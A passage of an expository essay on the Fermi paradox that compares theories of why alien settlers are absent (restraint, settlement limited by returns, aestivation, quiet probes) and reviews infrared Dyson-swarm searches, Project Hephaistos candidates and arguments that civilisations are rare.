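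Corbet says the weakest link in his argument is that it needs every civilisation to hold back, and a rough calculation supports him. If 100,000 civilisations exist at a time and each lasts a million years, about 500 million have existed over the past 5 billion years. For an even chance that none of them sent out probes without restraint, each must have had only about a one in 720 million chance of doing so. Boredom and fear are matters of taste, and tastes are unlikely to be that uniform. Ellery suggests that some civilisations might not hold back because a species that knows nothing of its neighbours' intentions has a military reason to explore everywhere. Even a hundred harmless encounters do not prove that the next will be harmless.

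### Settlement that stops when it stops paying

In Borisenko's account, civilisations expand through the whole Galaxy but leave gaps. Settlers benefit from having a few inhabited planets nearby, which spread the risk of disaster, shorten communication links, provide more evidence about what destroys civilisations, and leave fewer empty planets where an enemy could evolve. Each of these gains shrinks as the neighbourhood fills, and at some density another settlement is no longer worth its cost. Settlers at the edge always lack neighbours, so expansion continues and spans the whole habitable part of the Galaxy within about a billion years. Gaps remain behind the edge, and we would be living in one.

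Borisenko's is the only one of these accounts in which expansion stops solely because of its returns. He criticises the model by Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues for spreading settlers mechanically, without regard to what an intelligent civilisation would find worthwhile. His own range for the final density is so wide that it gives little indication of how large the gaps would be. An unsettled Earth would be unsurprising if 1 per cent of habitable planets were settled, but a one-in-a-hundred exception if 99 per cent were.

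The returns he counts are also those that go to existing settlements. People who moved to an empty system would get a star's worth of energy for themselves, even if their old neighbours gained nothing. The gaps would last only if, for hundreds of millions of years, every settlement around them prevented such moves or contained nobody who wanted to make one.

Borisenko expects long-lived civilisations to form a cooperative network for their common defence, which would destroy self-replicating probes as hostile. This would restrain expansion much as the political bans that Hanson expects would, except that neighbouring civilisations would do the enforcing. If this worked, it would answer the monocultural objection, since it needs only most civilisations, not all, to cooperate. Sagan and Newman suggested something similar in 1983, with machines that hunt down other machines. Kipping cites later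 modelling by Forgan, which found that such hunters generally do not meaningfully reduce the number of probes.

### Waiting for a colder universe

A civilisation might also stay inactive to wait for a colder universe, where computing can take less energy. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information in surroundings at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Space is now at 2.7 kelvin, so each erasure releases at least 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules. As the universe expands, it will cool towards about 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and the same store of energy will then allow some 10³⁰ times as many erasures.

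Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković concluded in *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* (2017) that a civilisation whose members lived as computer programs and wanted as much total computation as possible would save its resources and sleep until the universe was colder. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the biological term for an animal's sleep through a hot season. On this hypothesis, aliens may have spread long ago and now be dormant.

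Space will take more than a trillion years to cool that far, so a gain of 10³⁰ amounts to growth of about six billionths of a per cent a year. A civilisation that discounts the future at a higher rate, or sees a greater yearly risk of losing its stored resources, would do better to use them now. The monocultural objection applies fully here, since the hypothesis also works only if every impatient civilisation is absent or under the sleepers' control.

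Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel disputed the physics of the aestivation hypothesis in a comment published in 2019. They argued that a computer can put its waste heat somewhere other than the background of space. The universe today is full of matter that is far from maximum entropy, the most disordered state open to it, and each bit of that unused order can absorb the disorder from erasing one bit of data. For example, when a gas doubles in volume at a steady temperature, each molecule takes up the heat that erasing one bit releases, whatever the temperature. The supply of order limits the total amount of computing, and waiting does not increase that supply, so aliens have nothing to gain by sleeping first.

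The reply removes the main reason to wait but leaves a related reason to act early, since stars constantly use up the universe's order whether or not anyone computes with it. This makes an idle civilisation harder to explain.

### What each account predicts

All these accounts are consistent with the absence of alien settlers in the Solar System, so that absence cannot help us choose between them. They differ in what else should exist if they are true.

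| Account | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | Civilisations with up to hundreds of thousands of worlds, whose borders take millions of years to advance from one star to the next |
| Percolation | Large settled and empty regions side by side, with only stay-at-home colonies along the borders |
| Settlements that die | Ruins on many worlds that are now empty, possibly including very old traces on Earth |
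| Sustainable growth | Long-lived civilisations with small territories, which may have sent small unmanned probes as far as our Solar System |
| A technological plateau | Stray radio signals from civilisations little more advanced than ours, and no beacons, giant structures or alien artefacts anywhere |
| Settlement that stops paying | An inhabited planet within about 100 light years that signals to us on purpose, perhaps with a laser that flashes for a day or so every decade |
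| Aestivation | Idle civilisations that hold vast regions and stop stars and galaxies from wasting matter they mean to use later |

Some of these predictions contradict each other. A small derelict probe in the asteroid belt would fit Haqq-Misra and Baum's account, but Corbet says that an alien artefact in the Solar System would disprove his. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also conclude that if the Milky Way is empty because settlement is so efficient that even one wave would have filled it, then any other galaxy in which a starfaring civilisation did arise should be full.

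## Whether expansion would be visible, and what searches have found

A settled galaxy would stand out only if its settlers changed how it looked. The grabby-aliens model assumes that they do, and its estimate of expansion speed depends on this assumption. We see no regions of space altered by aliens, so if grabby civilisations exist, they must expand too fast for us to see many of them coming. But if settled galaxies look natural from a distance, slowly expanding civilisations could cover much of our sky without our knowing.

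### Circles in the sky

Hanson and colleagues expect settlers to change how their region of space looks, because harnessing resources on a large scale changes nearby processes. We might still fail to notice, because that region would be mostly empty and probably transparent.

They therefore also consider a case in which grabby civilisations look only subtly different and astronomers have not yet spotted the difference, though we would know if we lived inside one. The model's dates still hold in this case, because they come from the hard steps and the date humanity appeared. But we can no longer infer the speed of expansion from the empty sky. Slow expansion would then be possible, which would fit the economics, because cheap ships are slow. In the earlier example of settlers hopping between stars, the wave of settlement moves at 0.08c.

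Astronomers could look for the edges of slow waves. A wave that spreads evenly in every direction fills a ball, which we would see as a disc, its circular edge broken into arcs where it had met other waves. In the model's scenario with a power of 6 and waves at half lightspeed, the largest disc visible to the middle half of civilisations would have an edge between about 24° and 160° long, or roughly 50 to 300 times the width of the full Moon. Hanson and his coauthors leave open what would change at the edge, so astronomers would have to compare many properties of galaxies over large areas of sky.

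### Settlers who leave the resources behind

In "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998), Hanson expected long-settled space to look almost untouched. Settlers at the front would rush on, and few would stay far behind. Stragglers would be hurrying to catch up, so they would have no time to talk to us or to start slow projects that might produce large visible structures. This would leave "lone oases like ours, amid large quiet regions with vast unused resources".

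He listed some signs that such a wave had passed. Resources that support fast growth would be scarcer than natural processes alone could explain, because settlers would have used those first. The settlers might also have left rubbish and ship exhaust behind. Far away, we should see a "wall of colonization" where the front is now.

The 1998 and 2021 pictures differ on whether settlement prevents new civilizations from arising, as well as on what it would look like. The 2021 deadline exists only because settlers keep newcomers from arising in the space they hold. In the 1998 picture, a wave of settlement could pass the Solar System and leave Earth alone, and we could evolve behind it, so that kind of settlement sets no deadline.

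The economics mostly favours the 2021 picture. Frontier selection explains why the front moves on, but not why everyone leaves. Anyone who stayed would have a whole star to themselves and could surround it with collectors within a few centuries. The region would stay quiet only if nobody did this at any of its stars for billions of years. Hanson's own 2008 essay allows for settlers who stop racing outward and fill their oasis instead.

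Investors at home would also want the colony to grow. Suppose the machines stopped once they were collecting a billionth of a Sun-like star's light, which nobody could detect from another star. With the 500-tonne payload at a tenth of lightspeed, they would reach that stage about 190 years after launch. One year's output would then be about 23,000 times the launch energy, giving a break-even delay of some 330 years at 3 per cent, so the quiet colony would pay. But it would still be growing much faster than 3 per cent a year, so investors would gain by letting it use most of the star's light, which would make it conspicuous.

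This reasoning applies only to sponsors who want what the energy can produce. Sponsors who want insurance or knowledge have little reason to keep building, so their colonies could stay dim forever.

### Quiet expansion

Ivliev thinks expansion would nearly always be of this dim kind. His 2026 paper defines a threshold called "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", at which AI can run, repair and extend industry beyond the home planet with little help from living beings. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from it.

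His case for sending cheap probes as insurance is partly an answer to Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that civilisations would come to leave major decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would drop galactic expansion if the motives were prestige or romance. Ivliev accepts this about empires but not about backups. His rule is that a backup is worth sending if

pV > c

where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation without one, V is the value it places on survival, and c is the cost. Since c is tiny, almost any concern for survival is enough.

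The rule justifies sending some probes, but not using a galaxy's energy. Ivliev's probes are light, stay dormant for long periods, signal rarely, copy themselves only within fixed limits and avoid disturbing worlds with life. Even a billion of them, each with a square kilometre of solar panels at Earth's distance from a Sun-like star, would collect about one part in 10¹⁹ of the Galaxy's starlight.

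Ivliev concludes that the lack of a visible frontier is weaker evidence against expansion than Hanson and colleagues suppose. That is right, but it doesn't support the model's deadline for new civilisations to arise. Probes that leave living worlds alone don't stop new civilisations from arising there, so their makers would count as a quiet civilisation however far they had spread.

The monocultural objection also applies to Ivliev's argument, because universal restraint among the probes is as open to exceptions as universal refusal to expand. Automation lowers the cost of collectors as well as probes. If a million probes each had a one in 100 million chance per year of escaping the limits on copying, one would escape every century on average. Ivliev relies on audits and shutdown rules to prevent this, and they would have to work for millions of years.

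### Waste heat from whole galaxies

Settlers who use starlight cannot hide the energy, because they have to radiate nearly all of it away as heat. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested looking for this heat, and astronomers now call a cloud of collectors around a star a Dyson sphere or Dyson swarm. Collectors at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, would radiate most strongly at a wavelength of around 10 micrometres, in the mid-infrared. A settled galaxy would therefore look dimmer in visible light and brighter in the infrared, but interstellar dust has the same effect.

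*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier searches. Griffith and colleagues (2015) looked for unusual infrared colours in about 100,000 objects seen by the WISE satellite, but because of dusty galaxies they could detect only swarms that captured at least half of the starlight. Lacki (2016) searched a Planck satellite catalogue for galaxies hidden entirely behind screens barely warmer than empty space.

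The two latest searches appeared in 2026. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set an upper limit on a galaxy's waste heat by treating all of its light at 12 or 22 micrometres, plus a margin for error, as waste heat. Curtis and colleagues modelled the stars, gas, dust and central black hole of each galaxy from its brightness in 24 bands, from the ultraviolet to the infrared, then checked whether adding a swarm improved the fit.

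| Search | Galaxies | Share of starlight a swarm must capture for the search to apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues | about 100,000 | 50 to 80% or more | no clear case |
| Lacki | about 3 million | all of it | none |
| Huang and colleagues | 19,617 | about 21% of a galaxy like the Milky Way, at 300 kelvin | at most one galaxy in 6,200 |
| Curtis and colleagues | 129 | 4 to 5% in old, inactive galaxies, about 20% in spirals | none |

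The limits in the last two rows come from the chance of finding no swarms in a sample. If a fraction f of galaxies had swarms, the chance of finding none among N galaxies would be about e^(−fN), which falls to 5 per cent when fN is 3. For 129 galaxies, this gives a limit on f of about 2.3 per cent. Curtis and colleagues give 2.6 per cent for swarms that capture a quarter of the light, because their method would miss a few of them.

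The researchers measured how many swarms their search would miss by adding 1,419 artificial swarms of known size to the data. Galaxies with active black holes were the hardest to assess. One of them, M77, appeared to have a swarm that captured 18 per cent of its light. When the researchers excluded the galaxy's centre, where hot dust surrounds the black hole, the figure fell to 10 per cent, with a wide margin of error.

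Curtis and colleagues criticise Huang's team for excluding galaxies with the colours of active black holes or intense star formation, since a settled galaxy would have similar colours. Huang and colleagues found that including them hardly changed the limits. But their calculation counts only galaxies whose infrared light is already below the threshold, so it would leave out a galaxy glowing with waste heat instead of counting it as a detection. The limit of one in 6,200 is best read as applying to galaxies that look ordinary.

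Civilisations could also settle many stars without exceeding these limits. Lacki pointed out in 2019 that small stars are the natural targets for settlers who want a lasting supply of energy, since they are the most numerous and live longest. But most of a galaxy's light comes from its few brightest stars, so settlers could surround most of the stars and capture only a small share of the light.

The searches also leave a gap for cool swarms. Curtis and colleagues can detect only swarms warmer than about 100 kelvin, while Lacki's search covers only screens close to the temperature of empty space, 2.7 kelvin. A computer at 30 kelvin could in principle do ten times as much computation with each joule as one at 300 kelvin, but it would need 10,000 times the area to radiate the same heat, so most builders would probably choose warmer machines.

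These surveys are a weak test of the grabby-aliens model. Half of Huang's galaxies are within about 280 million light years. If a wave of expansion started at that distance and moved towards us at 0.9c, we would see it for only about 30 million years before it arrived, so the model predicts an empty neighbourhood. The surveys are a better test of civilisations that fill their own galaxy and stop. If such civilisations use their stars' energy heavily, they are rare among ordinary-looking galaxies, but the surveys cannot show whether that is because few civilisations arise or because few expand.

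### Swarms around nearby stars

Within the Milky Way, astronomers can look for individual swarms. Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, combined data from three sky surveys on about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years. In 2024 it reported unexplained infrared light from seven of them, all M dwarfs, the small red type that accounts for most of the Galaxy's stars. The light would fit swarms at 100 to 275 kelvin that captured 7 to 17 per cent of their star's output.

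Dust around young stars can produce a similar glow, so Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined the seven stars and three weaker candidates. Their masses, sizes and composition were normal for M dwarfs, and the spectra showed no sign of youth.

Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope have now explained two of the seven candidates. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) found that the infrared light came from a separate source about one arcsecond from each star, a dusty galaxy billions of light years behind it. A swarm that warm would lie about as close to its star as the Earth is to the Sun, or closer, and the telescope could not separate the two at that distance. The WISE satellite, which had supplied the infrared data, merged each star with the galaxy behind it because it blurs together anything closer than about 6 arcseconds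 at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22.

The original team had considered this possibility and thought it could affect only a few candidates. They estimated that about one star in 80,000 would have a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds, which gives two or three cases among the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. But Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those stars may have been detected only because a background galaxy made them look bright enough. The same estimate gives about 60 cases among all 5 million stars, though other parts of the search would have rejected many of them.

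Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked the remaining candidates by comparing each star's position with the centre of its infrared light. Earlier radio observations had traced the light of one candidate to a distant active galaxy. Ren and colleagues found strong evidence of contamination in two more, suggestive evidence in another and marginal evidence in two. Only two of the ten, labelled F and I, still show no obvious sign of contamination.

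That only weakly supports F and I, because the same test also missed the galaxy behind one of the stars that Webb observed. Zackrisson and colleagues consider it entirely possible that faint dusty galaxies explain all seven original candidates. Until Webb or a similar telescope observes the last two, a background galaxy is the much more likely explanation.

The search covered roughly one in 40,000 of the Galaxy's stars, and the swarms it singled out would have captured several per cent of a star's light. Quiet colonies would capture far less. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, using their method on our part of the Milky Way. That astronomer would confidently detect us only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 15 to 30 light years.

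### Artefacts in the Solar System

If probes are small and use little energy, the best place to look for one is our own solar system. Ivliev suggests searching the Moon, the asteroids and orbits where an object could stay for a very long time. Paul Davies and Robert Wagner had already proposed searching images taken from lunar orbit for alien machines. But there has been no systematic search, and Ivliev calls such work underdeveloped.

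The coverage is poor mainly because probes are small. A probe 10 metres across in the middle of the asteroid belt, as dark as an ordinary asteroid, would be hundreds of times too faint for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory to record in a single exposure. An orbiting camera could find an object that size on the Moon's surface, but not a buried one.

Ellery doubts that we could distinguish asteroids mined by a self-replicating probe from ones altered by natural processes. He considers the Moon a better place to look, because a probe might have set up its factory there. If the probe built nuclear reactors from lunar material, they would have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. Geologists could test this idea on lunar samples, though it assumes a good deal about how the probe worked. Ellery also suggests that a probe might have buried a gift in exchange for what it took, perhaps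 a machine that can build anything.

Ivliev argues that the absence of artefacts is already evidence that no old civilisation with such industry arose within reach of us. This evidence is very slight so far. If our observations had a one in a thousand chance of detecting an existing probe, finding none would reduce the odds that one exists by only 0.1 per cent.

### How much rarity alone could explain

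Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2019) that searches may have found nothing because there is nobody to find. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying single best guesses for factors such as the number of stars, the share with suitable planets and the chance that life begins on one. The answer often comes out large, which makes the lack of any sign of them look paradoxical. But some factors, especially the chance that life begins, are uncertain by many powers of ten. If we multiply whole ranges of possible values instead, a large share of the results describe an empty Galaxy. After allowing for the fact that we see nobody, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the chance that we are alone at between 53 and 99.6 per cent for the Galaxy, and between 39 and 85 per cent for the observable universe.

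An average can mislead, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the Galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets, and the chance that a civilisation arises on each is somewhere between 10⁻³⁰ and 1, with each tenfold range equally likely. The average number of civilisations is then about 145 million, but the chance that there are none is about two in three. The average comes almost entirely from the most optimistic possibilities.

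We can use the same example to see how much we can learn about incentives from silence. Suppose that if expansion pays, half of all civilisations expand, and if it doesn't, only one in a million does. The chance that nobody in the Galaxy has expanded is about 67 per cent if it pays and 86 per cent if it doesn't. Someone who thought it 50 per cent likely that expansion doesn't pay should therefore raise that probability to only about 56 per cent. The observer selection effect weakens the evidence further.

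The silence would matter much more if we knew civilisations were common. Suppose biologists could show that they arise on at least one suitable planet in a million. An empty Galaxy would then be practically impossible if half of all civilisations expanded, but would still have a chance of about 29 per cent if only one civilisation in a million did. We could therefore learn more about whether expansion pays from evidence about the origin of life than from another survey that finds nothing.
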